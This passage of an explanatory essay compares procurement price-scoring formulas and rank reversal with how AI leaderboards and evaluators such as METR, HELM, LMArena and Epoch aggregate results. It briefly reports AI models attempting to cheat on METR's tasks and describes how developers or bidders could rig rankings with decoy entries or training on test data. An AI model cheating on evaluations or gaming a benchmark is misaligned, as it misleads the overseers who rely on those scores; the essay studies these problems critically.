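METR's main rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, predates its test of Sol, so METR didn't invent it to lower Sol's score. Its page calls this "our standard methodology", and its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, shows the rule in use in November 2025.

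The rule still left METR much to decide after the results were in, because someone has to judge which attempts were cheating. In the November evaluation, METR ran an automated monitor over 385 attempts. The monitor flagged 27, and staff reviewed those by hand and judged 14 to be real cheating. Those 14 were only 4% of the attempts checked, but marking them as failures cut the estimated horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. METR says the 14 were unambiguous and that the higher figure wouldn't have changed its conclusions about risk. For Sol, METR says the result depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating, but it doesn't report how many attempts it classed as cheating.

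Other scoring details also change the horizon. METR takes the human time for a task as the average over people who succeeded at it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double across model generations changed by less than 10% in every variant tried. A change that raises every model's score by a similar proportion leaves the trend and the ranking mostly unchanged. How cheating is scored is a bigger problem because some models cheat far more than others.

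An evaluator can also choose the shape of the curve. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and refits the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It finds that difficulty is almost flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Like any reanalyst, Fithian had seen the results before choosing a new curve. But the argument for it is that it better predicts results left out of the fitting, and that test doesn't depend on which company's model comes out ahead. A buyer who picks a price formula after opening the bids has no such test, because no later fact shows what a week was worth.

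### Recounting GLUE

The rule that combines many tasks into one ranking can matter as much as the scoring of each task. GLUE, a benchmark from 2018, ranked systems by their average score on nine sets of language tasks. It is long out of date as a test of AI, but its leaderboard and that of its successor, SuperGLUE, were once standard evidence that machines had overtaken people at such tasks. In *VOTE'N'RANK*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) took the published scores of 30 GLUE entries, including a human baseline, and ranked them again using election rules, with each task as a voter that ranks the systems.

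The human baseline ranked fifteenth by average score but second under two of the voting rules, plurality and Dowdall. Plurality counts only how many tasks a system comes first in. Dowdall gives one point for first place on a task, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. Both rules give first places a lot of weight, and people had the best scores on several tasks. The Borda rule, which deducts the same number of points for each step down the ranking, did not change the top four.

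The top system on GLUE stayed first under all five voting rules in this comparison. On SuperGLUE, the average ranked a machine first, but three of the rules ranked people first. Anyone who wanted to announce that machines had passed people, or that they hadn't, could have found a respectable rule to support the claim.

Rofin and colleagues also did an analysis similar to the procurement theorems. They asked whether any set of task weights would make a given system the overall winner, meaning that no other system beat it in a head-to-head comparison across the weighted tasks. On SuperGLUE, such weights existed for 10 of the 22 entries. The model T5, for instance, wins if two question-answering scores each get half the weight and all other scores get none. No weights could make any of the other 12 win, much as no slope could make Supplier 2 win at €4,600.

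The T5 weights would look absurd on a real leaderboard, but the voting rules are harder to object to. Rofin and colleagues say there is no correct ranking to check the rules against, and they recommend different rules for different purposes. That advice is reasonable for an evaluator who knows the purpose before seeing the scores, but one who already has the scores can choose a purpose that justifies whichever rule makes a preferred model win.

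### Why honest evaluators need the constraint too

One could argue that these problems come from dishonest evaluators, and that an honest one should be free to correct a bad formula or a faulty task whenever it finds one. This is partly right, since METR would have helped nobody by leaving in tasks it knew were broken.

Even an honest evaluator who looks for faults after seeing the results tends to check some results more closely than others. In the November 2025 evaluation, METR reviewed many of the failed attempts by an earlier version of the model and identified seven problematic tasks, some of them ambiguous and some requiring tools that the model didn't have. Leaving them out raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this "a highly biased procedure" because it had examined only failures, so it would have missed any faults that let the model pass.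 Even if all seven exclusions were right, the new figure would still be biased upwards. METR kept the lower figure as its main result and reported the other as a check.

The same thing can happen without anyone wanting a particular result. Evaluators usually check a surprising score more carefully than one that looks about right. They fix real errors in the surprising scores but miss errors in the others, so the final table ends up closer to what they expected than the data warrant.

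Outsiders also can't see whether the evaluator is honest. Suppose the buyer in the small tender adopts the relative linear formula after opening the bids, and Supplier 2 wins by less than a tenth of a point. The official might have chosen the formula because a week really is worth about €120 to the office, or to make Supplier 2 win. The file would contain the same formula and arithmetic either way, so the losing suppliers can't tell which happened, and an honest official has no way to prove their motive.

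Publishing the result under every reasonable treatment, as METR did for Sol, is a partial answer because it shows readers how much the result depends on the choice of treatment. That may be enough for a research estimate. It helps less when somebody has to act on the result, since a buyer awarding a contract must choose one supplier even if different treatments favor different suppliers. METR also had to judge whether Sol could fully automate AI research. It concluded that Sol could not, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

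Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Outsiders can't check what happened in that review, but METR's earlier public report shows that it was already counting cheating as failure in November 2025. Preregistration would give outsiders the same kind of evidence for the decisions METR made later.

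## How can a losing bid change the winner?

If a price formula scores bids relative to one another, a supplier with no chance of winning may change who gets the contract by deciding to bid. Procurement researchers call this rank reversal, which means that the order of two bids, or the winner, changes only because a losing bid joins or leaves the tender. Publishing the formula before the bids arrive stops the buyer from choosing the winner by choosing a formula after seeing the bids, but it doesn't prevent rank reversal.

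### Two formulas tied to the lowest price

Two relative price formulas are especially common. In both, the cheapest bid gets the maximum, M, and every other bid's points depend on its own price, p, and the lowest price, L:

- Curved: M × L / p
- Linear: M × (2 − p / L)

A bid at twice the lowest price gets half the points under the curved formula and none under the linear one. South African law requires the linear formula, while Portugal bans both.

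The trouble lies in the gap between two bids. If one bid costs p₁ and a dearer one costs p₂, the cheaper bid leads on price by:

- Curved: M × L × (1/p₁ − 1/p₂)
- Linear: M × (p₂ − p₁) / L

Both formulas depend on L, the lowest price, which may come from a third bidder. If a new supplier undercuts everyone, L falls, and the gap in price points between the other two bids shrinks under the curved formula and widens under the linear one. Their quality points and the advertised weights don't change, so the curved formula favours the better, more expensive bid more than before, while the linear formula shifts towards the cheaper one. Lunander (2009), in *En logisk fälla* ("A Logical Trap"), a report for the Swedish Competition Authority, shows that as the lowest price approaches zero, quality alone decides between the other two bids under the curved formula, and price alone decides under the linear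 one.

Lunander also calculates the lowest price at which two bids tie. If the dearer bid leads by d quality points, the tie comes at:

- Curved: L = d × p₁ × p₂ / (M × (p₂ − p₁))
- Linear: L = M × (p₂ − p₁) / d

### A fourth bid in the small tender

In the three-bid tender from the previous section, the relative linear formula was 75 − 35 × p / L, so 35 takes the place of M in the tie calculation. Supplier 2 won narrowly. It charges €300 more than Supplier 1 and leads it by three delivery points, so the two tie when the lowest price is 35 × 300 / 3, or €3,500. Telgen and Schotanus point out that a fourth bid below that price hands the contract to Supplier 1, even if the fourth supplier's quality is dismal. Suppose the newcomer asks €3,400 and needs 30 weeks:

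| Supplier | Price | Delivery time | Total with three bids | Total with four bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €4,200 | 18 weeks | 82.0 | **73.8** |
| 2 | €4,500 | 15 weeks | **82.5** | 73.7 |
| 3 | €4,750 | 13 weeks | 82.4 | 73.1 |
| 4 | €3,400 | 30 weeks | – | 70.0 |

The newcomer finishes last. Under the curved formula, the same bid would instead have helped Supplier 3, the most expensive supplier, whose lead would have grown from less than 0.04 points to about 0.4.

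Withdrawing a losing bid can also change the winner. If Supplier 1, which ranked last of the original three, withdraws under the linear formula, the lowest price rises to €4,500 and Supplier 3 beats Supplier 2 by 85.06 points to 85.00.

The curved formula can change the winner too. Bowsher (2015), in *Random Effects of Scoring Price in a Tender Evaluation*, gives an example with 60 points for price and 40 for quality. Bidder A asks 400 and gets 38 for quality, B asks 350 and gets 32, and C asks 300 and gets 20. B wins with 83.4 points to A's 83. Then D joins with a price of 250 and a quality score of 15, and A wins with 75.5 while B drops to 74.9. By the tie formula, any price from D under 280, which is only about 7% below C's price, would have put A ahead of B.

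Some formulas spread the price points between the lowest and the highest bid. The Swedish Energy Markets Inspectorate used one in 2008 to buy communications advice. The highest price among the eleven bids was 1,500 kronor. Lunander recalculated the result and found that if one of the bidders had asked 8,300 kronor instead, a different supplier would have won. Such a high bid would have shrunk the differences in price points among the other bids, so the one with the best quality would have won.

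Buyers can also score quality relative to other bids. In a 2009 Swedish tender for IT consultants, Accenture offered so much staff capacity that its index was nearly thirteen times the average of its rivals, whose capacity points fell almost to zero. Accenture asked the highest price but still won the last of the five places on the contract. In Lunander's simulation, a much smaller capacity offer would have earned Accenture the same full marks for capacity but left it eighth, because its rivals would have kept more of their points.

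### An accomplice who bids to lose

Telgen and Schotanus warn that Supplier 1 could rig the small tender by asking a friendly firm to submit the extra bid, perhaps in return for a later favour. Because the formula is published, the two firms can work out in advance how a cheap bid will change the result.

The riggers still face practical difficulties. The accomplice has to lose, because if it wins it must deliver at a ruinous price. With a 30-week delivery time, it would win at any price below about €3,130, so it has to bid between that and €3,500. The riggers must hit this range without seeing the other sealed bids. A worse offer widens the range, as long as the buyer accepts the offer as valid.

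The buyer can also demand an explanation for an abnormally low bid. Stilger and colleagues report that various countries set the threshold at 20% below the average. That would catch a crude attempt but not the €3,400 bid, which is only 19% below the average of the four bids.

A supplier can exploit relative scoring alone. *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders* (Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues, 2022) describes a tender in which the buyer scores several prices separately with linear relative formulas. A supplier can bid a very low price for one item, which greatly lowers its rivals' scores, and recover the money by charging a lot for another. It may score higher than it would with ordinary prices, while the buyer gets less for its money.

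A losing bidder has few grounds to challenge the result in court. Bowsher, a barrister, says that bidders accept the evaluation method when they enter the tender, so it is usually too late to object at the end. The legal scholar Manunza writes in *Achieving a sustainable and just society through public procurement* that the principles of transparency and equal treatment mostly govern how a buyer handles its criteria, and offer no tangible protection against the arithmetic of the scoring method.

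### Utrecht's printers

The best-known dispute about rank reversal began without any rigging. In April 2011 the Dutch city of Utrecht invited bids for a four-year contract to rent printers and copiers. Océ came first, Xerox second and Ricoh third. The city then disagreed with Océ about the tiered rates in Océ's bid and declared the bid invalid. When the city recalculated the relative scores of the two remaining bids, Ricoh overtook Xerox.

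Xerox sued, arguing that the second-placed bidder should move up. The Dutch IT news site Computable reported that the court in Utrecht sided with the city. The judge held that the tender had made it clear enough that recalculation was possible, and that an invalid bid cannot influence the ranking of valid ones. The judge added that if Océ's bid had been valid and only the talks had failed, the original order would have stood and Xerox would have been next.

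The appeal court in Arnhem reversed this in October 2012. According to Computable, the court read the tender documents as a promise to keep the original ranking if the winner dropped out. If the city had wanted to recalculate, it should have said so there. The court barred the award to Ricoh and ordered the city to meet Xerox.

Stilger and colleagues describe the same case without names, and some of their facts differ. In their version, which an earlier section followed, the city rejected the winner after its first delivery. They don't mention that Xerox won the appeal, but they report that the court found nothing wrong with the relative method itself.

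Xerox gained little from its victory, because the city withdrew the whole tender. Ricoh took the case to the Supreme Court, Computable reported. Xerox sued again over the withdrawal, and the court in that case considered an extension of the city's existing contract with Ricoh the obvious stopgap while the city prepared a new tender, according to Computable. In May 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court held, on grounds of transparency, that scores did not need to be recalculated after a top bid had dropped out, according to a legal commentary published by Uitgeverij Paris.

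Neither answer is satisfactory. If the buyer keeps the old order, a bid that should not have counted determines which of the other two ranks higher. If it recalculates, a supplier loses, through someone else's mistake, a place it had already earned. The buyer can at least announce its choice in advance, which would have settled the Utrecht dispute.

### How often it happens

Dutch buyers often defended relative formulas by calling rank reversal a theoretical curiosity. To test this, Schotanus and colleagues collected 303 Dutch tenders, 252 of them from a central office that buys for six ministries. They excluded tenders with absolute formulas or several relative price criteria, which left 211. For each, they calculated whether a fictional extra bid could change the winner without winning itself, and what price that bid would need.

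| Tenders | Number | Share in which an added losing bid could change the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Curved formula | 162 | 14.2% |
| Linear formula | 49 | 10.2% |
| No quality threshold | 100 | 19.0% |
| Quality threshold | 111 | 8.1% |
| Two or three bids | 105 | 10.5% |
| Four or more bids | 97 | 17.5% |

These rates imply that 28 of the 211 tenders, or about 13%, were vulnerable. In 75 tenders the winner had both the best price and the best quality, so no extra bid could have displaced it. Among the other 136, about one in five was vulnerable. The rate also varied with the weight given to price. It was about one in five when price carried between 20% and 60% of the weight, and 4.4% when price carried less than 20%.

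The difference between the curved and linear formulas may be chance, since only five linear tenders were vulnerable. The effect of a quality threshold is easier to believe, because the small tender shows how it works. If the buyer had rejected any bid slower than 25 weeks, a fourth bid would have at least 35 delivery points and would win with a price below €3,500. Any fourth bid cheap enough to put Supplier 1 ahead of Supplier 2 would therefore win the tender itself.

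Removing bids changes the winner much less often. When Schotanus and colleagues removed the cheapest bid, rank reversal occurred in about 2.4% of the tenders. They also simulated thousands of tenders to see when the risk rises. With the curved formula and no quality threshold, the risk grew from 2.1% with three bids to 4.8% with eight. It almost vanished when prices were close together, and more than doubled when the standard deviation of prices rose from 20% to 30%. No standard distribution fitted the real prices, so the simulations assume a normal one. The direction of these effects is therefore more reliable than their exact size.

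Stilger and colleagues found similar rates in 315 other Dutch tenders with at least three bids. They removed the winner, as happened in Utrecht, and checked whether the runner-up took its place. The runner-up failed to win in 1.90% of tenders under the curved formula and 1.59% under the linear one. The rate was 10.16% under the worst of the 22 relative formulas they tested. Removing a losing bid changed the result in only 0.07% of cases under the curved formula and never under the linear one. Most losing bids aren't the cheapest, so removing them doesn't change the lowest price.

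The rates for added and removed bids measure different things. For each tender, Schotanus and colleagues searched for an extra losing bid that would change the winner, so the 13% is the share of tenders that a well-informed rigger could have manipulated or a newcomer could have upset by accident. It is not the share of real contracts decided by a losing bid. The figures for removed bids are closer to the risk in an honest tender, and buyers rarely remove a bid after announcing the ranking.

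### The case for relative formulas

Defenders of relative scoring can point out that the harmful extra bids were extreme. On average, they had to be 42% cheaper than the lowest real price, whereas the two lowest prices differed by at most 20% in 60% of the tenders. A supplier is unlikely to bid that low by accident, and the buyer would probably ask how it meant to deliver.

Lunander similarly concluded from 90 Swedish tenders, nearly all using the curved formula, that reasonable changes in the lowest price would be unlikely to alter most outcomes. In 46 of the 82 tenders with a single price, some losing bid would have caught up with the winner if the lowest price had been low enough. On average, it would have had to be 55% lower. The figure of 46 is on the high side because Lunander left out tenders whose winner was both cheapest and best, and did not require the new cheapest bid to lose.

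In a handful of the Swedish tenders, though, cutting the lowest price by 5% to 10% would have changed which bidder ranked first. In one of the report's examples, a purchase of IT consultants, the lowest hourly rate was 655 kronor, and a rate of 625 would have swapped the top two bidders. Both would still have won places because the buyers took on five suppliers, but in a tender with one winner, the swap would have given the contract to a different bidder.

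Relative formulas also do harm that a count of reversals misses, because suppliers have to write their bids without knowing how much quality will be worth. Lunander imagines a supplier choosing between a bid at 150 with a quality score of 4 and one at 300 with a score of 5, under the curved formula with a 40% weight on price. If the lowest price is 80, the more expensive bid beats a rival at 200 with a score of 4.5, while the cheaper bid loses to it. If the lowest price is 100, the cheaper bid beats that rival and the more expensive one loses. Even a supplier who knew exactly what the rival would offer couldn't tell which bid to submit without also knowing the lowest price.

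The better argument for relative scoring is that the buyer may not know what a fair price is. Stilger and colleagues find it understandable that buyers use the cheapest bid as a yardstick, since that bid is their best evidence of what the market can offer. They see much less reason to use the highest or average price. Schotanus and colleagues would allow relative formulas in exceptional cases, such as when the buyer knows little about prices and the weight on price is very low or very high.

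Manunza calls relative scoring unprofessional, arguing that it shows the buyer doesn't know how much it cares about differences in performance. That is harsh on a small town buying something for the first time, but under a relative formula the cheapest bidder does determine how much quality is worth.

### Fixing the yardstick in advance

An absolute formula removes the problem entirely. The buyer replaces the lowest price with reference values that it chooses and publishes before the tender. A common version sets a price range and spreads the points evenly across it:

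points = M × (top of range − price) / (top of range − bottom of range)

If the price range in the small tender is set at €3,000 to €7,800, each €120 difference in price is worth one point, the same as a week of delivery time. Supplier 2 then wins with 72.5 points, and no bid from a fourth supplier can change how it ranks against Suppliers 1 and 3.

Lunander prefers to express quality in money instead of converting prices into points. The buyer announces what each improvement is worth, adjusts every bid accordingly and chooses the lowest adjusted price. If each week of waiting costs the buyer €120, the three bids come to €6,360, €6,300 and €6,310. The accomplice's bid, at €3,400 and 30 weeks, comes to €7,000 and does not affect which bid wins. Some Swedish critics objected that the law required buyers to express weights as percentages, but the courts accepted both approaches.

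Ten of the 14 absolute formulas that Stilger and colleagues gathered need a reference price, a price range or some similar input, so the buyer has to do more work beforehand to study the market and may get it wrong. Suppose the buyer in the small tender had expected prices between €5,000 and €7,000. All three bids are below that range. If the buyer caps the price score at 40, each supplier gets full marks on price and Supplier 3 wins on speed alone. If the buyer lets the score keep rising past 40 along the same line, a week is worth only €50 and Supplier 1 wins. The buyer therefore has to announce in advance how it will score prices outside the range, because choosing that rule after seeing the bids would mean choosing the winner.

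A ratio of quality to price needs no reference value and doesn't depend on other bids. SHMA's *Evaluating price in public procurement*, a law firm's guide, reports that the UK government has recommended such ratios since 2020 and advised against relative price scoring without a specific, approved business reason. In the guide's example, a bid with a quality score of 60 and a price of 40 beats one with a score of 30 and a price of 25, although the second would win under the curved formula with equal weights. But a simple ratio has no weights, so a buyer who cares much more about quality than price can't express that.

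Dutch practice has also moved away from relative scoring. Pianoo, the Dutch government's procurement advice centre, recommends against it because the result can be distorted if the top bid drops out, as Uitgeverij Paris notes. The buying office that supplied most of the tenders studied by Schotanus and colleagues used their findings to start a change programme, and by the time they published, it used relative formulas only in exceptional cases.

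## Can adding a model reorder an AI leaderboard?

Rank reversal has far more chances to occur on a leaderboard than in a tender. All the bids in a tender arrive by one deadline, and in the Dutch data an extra bid had to be unusually cheap to change the winner. New models join a leaderboard throughout the year, and the evaluator recalculates the ranking each time. Under some aggregation rules, adding models that never come near the top can change which of the leaders ranks first.

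### Rules that compare a model with its rivals

The arithmetic mean and the median are absolute rules, so adding a model to the leaderboard can't change the order of the models already on it.

Mean win rate is relative. On each task, the evaluator works out what share of the other models a model beats, and then averages these shares over the tasks:

mean win rate = average over tasks of (other models beaten / number of other models)

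Average rank (the mean of a model's places on the tasks) and the Borda count give the same order when no scores are tied.

Elo-type ratings estimate each model's strength from its wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons. A jointly fitted index estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, from one table of results. Both make a model's score depend on other models' results, though less obviously than a win rate does.

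Pairwise majority places one model above another if the first wins on more tasks. The comparison depends only on those two models' results, so adding a third model cannot change it, but the comparisons don't always produce a ranking.

### How two weak models can swap the leaders

Suppose A and B are the only models on a leaderboard with three tasks. A beats B on the first two and loses on the third, so their mean win rates are 0.67 and 0.33. Then C and D join. They score below both on tasks 1 and 2, and between B and A on task 3:

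| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean score | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 76 | 54 | **70** | **0.67** | 0.67 |
| B | 72 | 68 | 61 | 67 | 0.33 | **0.78** |
| C | 60 | 56 | 58 | 58 | – | 0.44 |
| D | 50 | 45 | 55 | 50 | – | 0.11 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. A win rate measures the lead between two models by how many places apart they rank. A's lead on each of the first two tasks is still one place, but B's lead on the third has grown from one place to three. In points, A still leads by 8 on each of the first two tasks, and B still leads by 7 on the third. The added models have given the third task more weight relative to the other two, much as a very low bid changes how many euros a week of delivery time is worth.

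If only C had joined, A and B would have tied with a win rate of 0.67. If ten models like C and D had joined, B's win rate would have been 0.94 and A's would still have been 0.67.

C and D trail B on every task, as two smaller versions of B might. Developers often release a model in several sizes, so releasing them all could move the largest one above a rival even if nobody planned it. A developer who did plan it would be using the accomplice's trick from the rigged tender. The accomplice has to avoid winning the contract at a ruinous price, but a weak model on the leaderboard does its developer little harm. Under the mean score, adding the smaller models would not change how the largest one ranks against its rival.

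### How the main leaderboards score

HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), began with mean win rates because its tasks used different metrics, and an average of scores on different scales means little. In 2025, its Capabilities leaderboard used mean scores instead. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) write in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that the change was made because win rates depend on the set of models and are sensitive to small differences in task scores. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) also reports mean scores, such as 0.786 for the best open-weights model. HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, so it is now more a precedent than an active leaderboard.

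LMArena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, uses a relative rule. It fits what statisticians call a Bradley–Terry model to its users' votes. Each AI model gets a strength, θ, and the chance that users prefer x to y depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^(θy − θx))

According to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026), LMArena weights the recorded votes so that rarely matched pairs of models count as much as common ones, then chooses the model strengths that make those votes most likely. It shows models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap.

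Adding a model can reorder the leaderboard because users want different things, and a single strength per model has to average over their preferences. If one number per model did explain the votes, a new model would add data without favouring anyone. When every pair counts equally, the fitted strengths rank the models by win rate, meaning their average share of the vote against all the others. Suppose three equal groups of users rank the models in the same orders as the three tasks above. A gets two thirds of the votes against B and leads while only those two compete. After C and D join, A averages 67% against the other three and B averages 78%, so B moves into first place.

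Pairwise vote shares also don't show how much users disagree. Haghtalab and colleagues construct two populations that produce identical vote shares for every pair of six models. Every user's favourite is among the leaderboard's top three in one population, while in the other, 40% of users rank the models in exactly the reverse of the leaderboard's order and dislike all three.

TabArena, a leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables of data, used Elo as its main metric in June 2026. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) compared the models that ranked in the top ten on at least one of four measures, and found that Elo, average rank and win rate put them in nearly the same order. When they added an imaginary model that came sixth on every dataset, it ranked first overall under Elo and average rank. Another imaginary model, which came first on more than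 half the datasets and last on the rest, missed the top ten under four of the five main metrics. These metrics favour a model that is never bad over one that is often the best, which suits a user who wants a safe default and has no time to test alternatives.

The *HUMAINE* leaderboard explicitly scores models relative to each other. A model's score is its expected total from one comparison with every other model, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. With 27 models the maximum is 26, so adding a model changes even the maximum score.

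### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, and a plain average would punish a model that had taken only the hard ones. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index instead works out how hard the benchmarks are from the models that have taken more than one. The equation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

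A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. For example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same estimated difficulty, but going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Other things being equal, the steeper benchmark separates similar models better and has more influence on their index values.

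Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. If a new model does well on every benchmark except one, the estimates for that benchmark may change to make it harder or less informative, which changes the capability estimates of the other models tested on it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a model's value may shift slightly even when its own data have not changed. Slight shifts should reorder only models whose values were already close, and Epoch publishes a 90% credible interval for each value.

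Fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 sets the scale, but the difficulties and slopes can still change. An evaluator could prevent that by estimating them once and using those values to score later models. The single-field versions of the index described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* come close to this, because they take difficulties and slopes from the general index and estimate only the models' capabilities. But the general index keeps changing, so the values taken from it change too.

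The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Google DeepMind funded the paper, and some of its researchers co-wrote it. Epoch owns the index and runs it independently.

### Arrow's condition

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no voting system based on ranked ballots can have a short list of attractive properties all at once. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem for benchmarks, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. A rule that uses only each task's ranking cannot meet all of these conditions:

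- No single task dictates the result.
- If every task ranks X above Y, the leaderboard does too.
- The order of X and Y on the leaderboard depends only on how each task orders X and Y.
- The rule gives a ranking for any combination of task rankings, with at least three models and three tasks.

Arrow called the third condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A leaderboard that violates it can undergo rank reversal. Mean win rate meets the first two conditions by design and always produces a ranking, so it must violate the third.

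Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks. Four tasks rank three models X, Y, Z, three rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. X and Y tie, with ten wins each over the nine tasks. A fourth model then joins. It comes just above Z on the first seven tasks and last on the other two, and Y moves ahead by 19 wins to 16. (The paper prints 17, which doesn't affect the order.)

Under pairwise majority, adding a model can't change which of two existing models beats the other, but on the same nine tasks this method gives no ranking. X beats Y on six tasks, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five, so whichever model the evaluator puts first, another beats it on most tasks.

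The theorem doesn't apply to the arithmetic mean, because the mean uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The evaluator then has to assume that ten points on one task are worth ten points on another. Where that is plainly false, win rates can be defended in much the same way as relative price formulas. An evaluator who doesn't know whether five points is a big lead can learn something from how many models score within that gap, much as a buyer learns about prices from the cheapest bid. Added models are somewhat relevant in that case, but they are poor evidence when a dozen of them are near-copies of one another.

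### Variety against stability

Arrow's theorem shows that reversals are possible but not how large they get. To measure their size on eleven benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt ranked only the top 20% of the models. They then searched the remaining 80% for the set of models that would change this ranking most if added. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model could move by half the length of the ranking or more.

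Half the length of the list is sometimes a short distance. Seven of the eleven benchmarks covered 26 models each, so the top group had about five models and half its length was two places. For the three HELM benchmarks, which had 67 models, it would be six places. The search also looked for the worst case, so the result, like the 13% of Dutch tenders that a well-chosen losing bid could have overturned, is closer to what a manipulator could achieve than to what happens by chance.

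Adding a model can't reorder the others on a benchmark that averages scores, so Zhang and Hardt tested these benchmarks differently. They calculated what would happen if they replaced some of the answers in a task's key with random labels. This pulls every model's score towards chance by the same proportion. The task still ranks the models in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink, so the task counts for less in the average.

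Zhang and Hardt compared this sensitivity with each benchmark's diversity, meaning how much the ranking of models varies from task to task. SuperGLUE had a diversity of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in the worst case a model moved by a third of the list. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixes mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and a model could move by 86% of the list. Across the benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 or 0.77, depending on how one measures a change in ranking. For those that use win rates, it was lower, at 0.61 or 0.50, perhaps partly because Zhang and Hardt had to fill in missing scores.

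Much of this trade-off is unavoidable. If every task ranks the models in the same order, changing the tasks' weights can't change the overall ranking, but then one task would have been enough. Evaluators add tasks because they expect the rankings to differ, and the more the rankings differ, the more the result depends on how the evaluator combines the tasks.

The test for averages is harsh, though, because it could replace 99% or more of a task's answers with random labels. That nearly deletes the task, and few people would call it an irrelevant change. When at least half of every task's labels had to stay correct, the largest move on the Open LLM Leaderboard was still 45% of the list, down from 86%.

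### When a stable ranking exists

Arrow's fourth condition requires a rule to work for every conceivable set of rankings, but real benchmarks produce only some of them. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ask when the rankings have enough structure for pairwise majority to work. They use HELM's results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and treat the metrics as the voters. One model beats another on a subject if it does better on most of the metrics, such as accuracy, running time and length of output.

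They first show that adding one model can reorder the others when models are ranked by average place. On high-school world history, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average place on those three metrics, and Claude-3-Opus came third. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude-3-Opus dropped to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 ran faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude-3-Opus down a place on running time and left GPT-3.5 where it was. Similar reversals were possible in 44 of the 57 subjects. Few people would give speed and brevity two-thirds of the weight, so these rankings are more fragile than most that an evaluator would publish, but the mechanism is the same as in the example with A and B.

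With an odd number of metrics, pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking that newcomers can't reorder if the metrics' rankings have either of two kinds of structure, as long as the newcomers don't break it:

- **Single-peaked:** the models fit on a line, for instance from small to large, so that each metric has a favourite spot and likes models less the further they are from it.
- **Group-separable:** any set of models splits into two groups such that each metric places one group entirely above the other.

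A third condition, which also works with an even number, is that any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

Questions on human aging illustrate the first kind. On these questions, one version of GPT-4 is the most accurate, GPT-3.5 is the fastest, and another version of GPT-4 is the briefest. All three metrics still fit a line with the briefest model in the middle, and that model beats each of the others on two of the three metrics.

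Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics and found that 46.5% met at least one condition in all 57 subjects. When all the metrics were variants of accuracy, the rankings were single-peaked throughout in 99% of cases, but the result matters least there because such metrics hardly disagree. With one accuracy metric and two for efficiency, the rankings were single-peaked in only about 40% of individual cases. Pairwise majority still gave a consistent ranking in 81% of all individual cases with these three metrics, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

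Of the 83 model sets, 60 had only three to five models. Larger sets met the conditions less often, so a public leaderboard with hundreds of entries would probably be less likely to meet them.

Before publishing, an evaluator can at least check whether pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking, and report it if so. If it doesn't, one model may still beat all the others. Failing that, the evaluator can publish a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, another collection of machine-learning results, 40 gave a consistent ranking and 21 more had a single model that beat all the others. Of the remaining 19, 18 had a shortlist smaller than the full set of models.

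### Bribing a benchmark

So far the evidence favours absolute scoring, as it did in procurement. A different kind of manipulation, training a model on the benchmark's own test data, counts against it. The aggregation rule affects how much of the benchmark a developer must train on to reach first place.

Gordienko and colleagues, in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, model benchmark rigging as an election problem called shift bribery. A briber pays voters to move a favoured candidate up their ballots without reordering the other candidates. The tasks are again the voters, and training on a task's test data is the bribe. A voter's price doesn't depend on how far the candidate moves, so the briber always buys first place on that voter's ballot. They ask how few voters the briber must pay for the candidate to win.

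The theoretical model rests on several assumptions, most of which favour the developer. Training on a task gives a perfect score on it, has no effect on the other tasks and leaves rival models unchanged, and every task costs the same. In reality, leaked test data may raise a score only partly and may make an AI model worse at something else.

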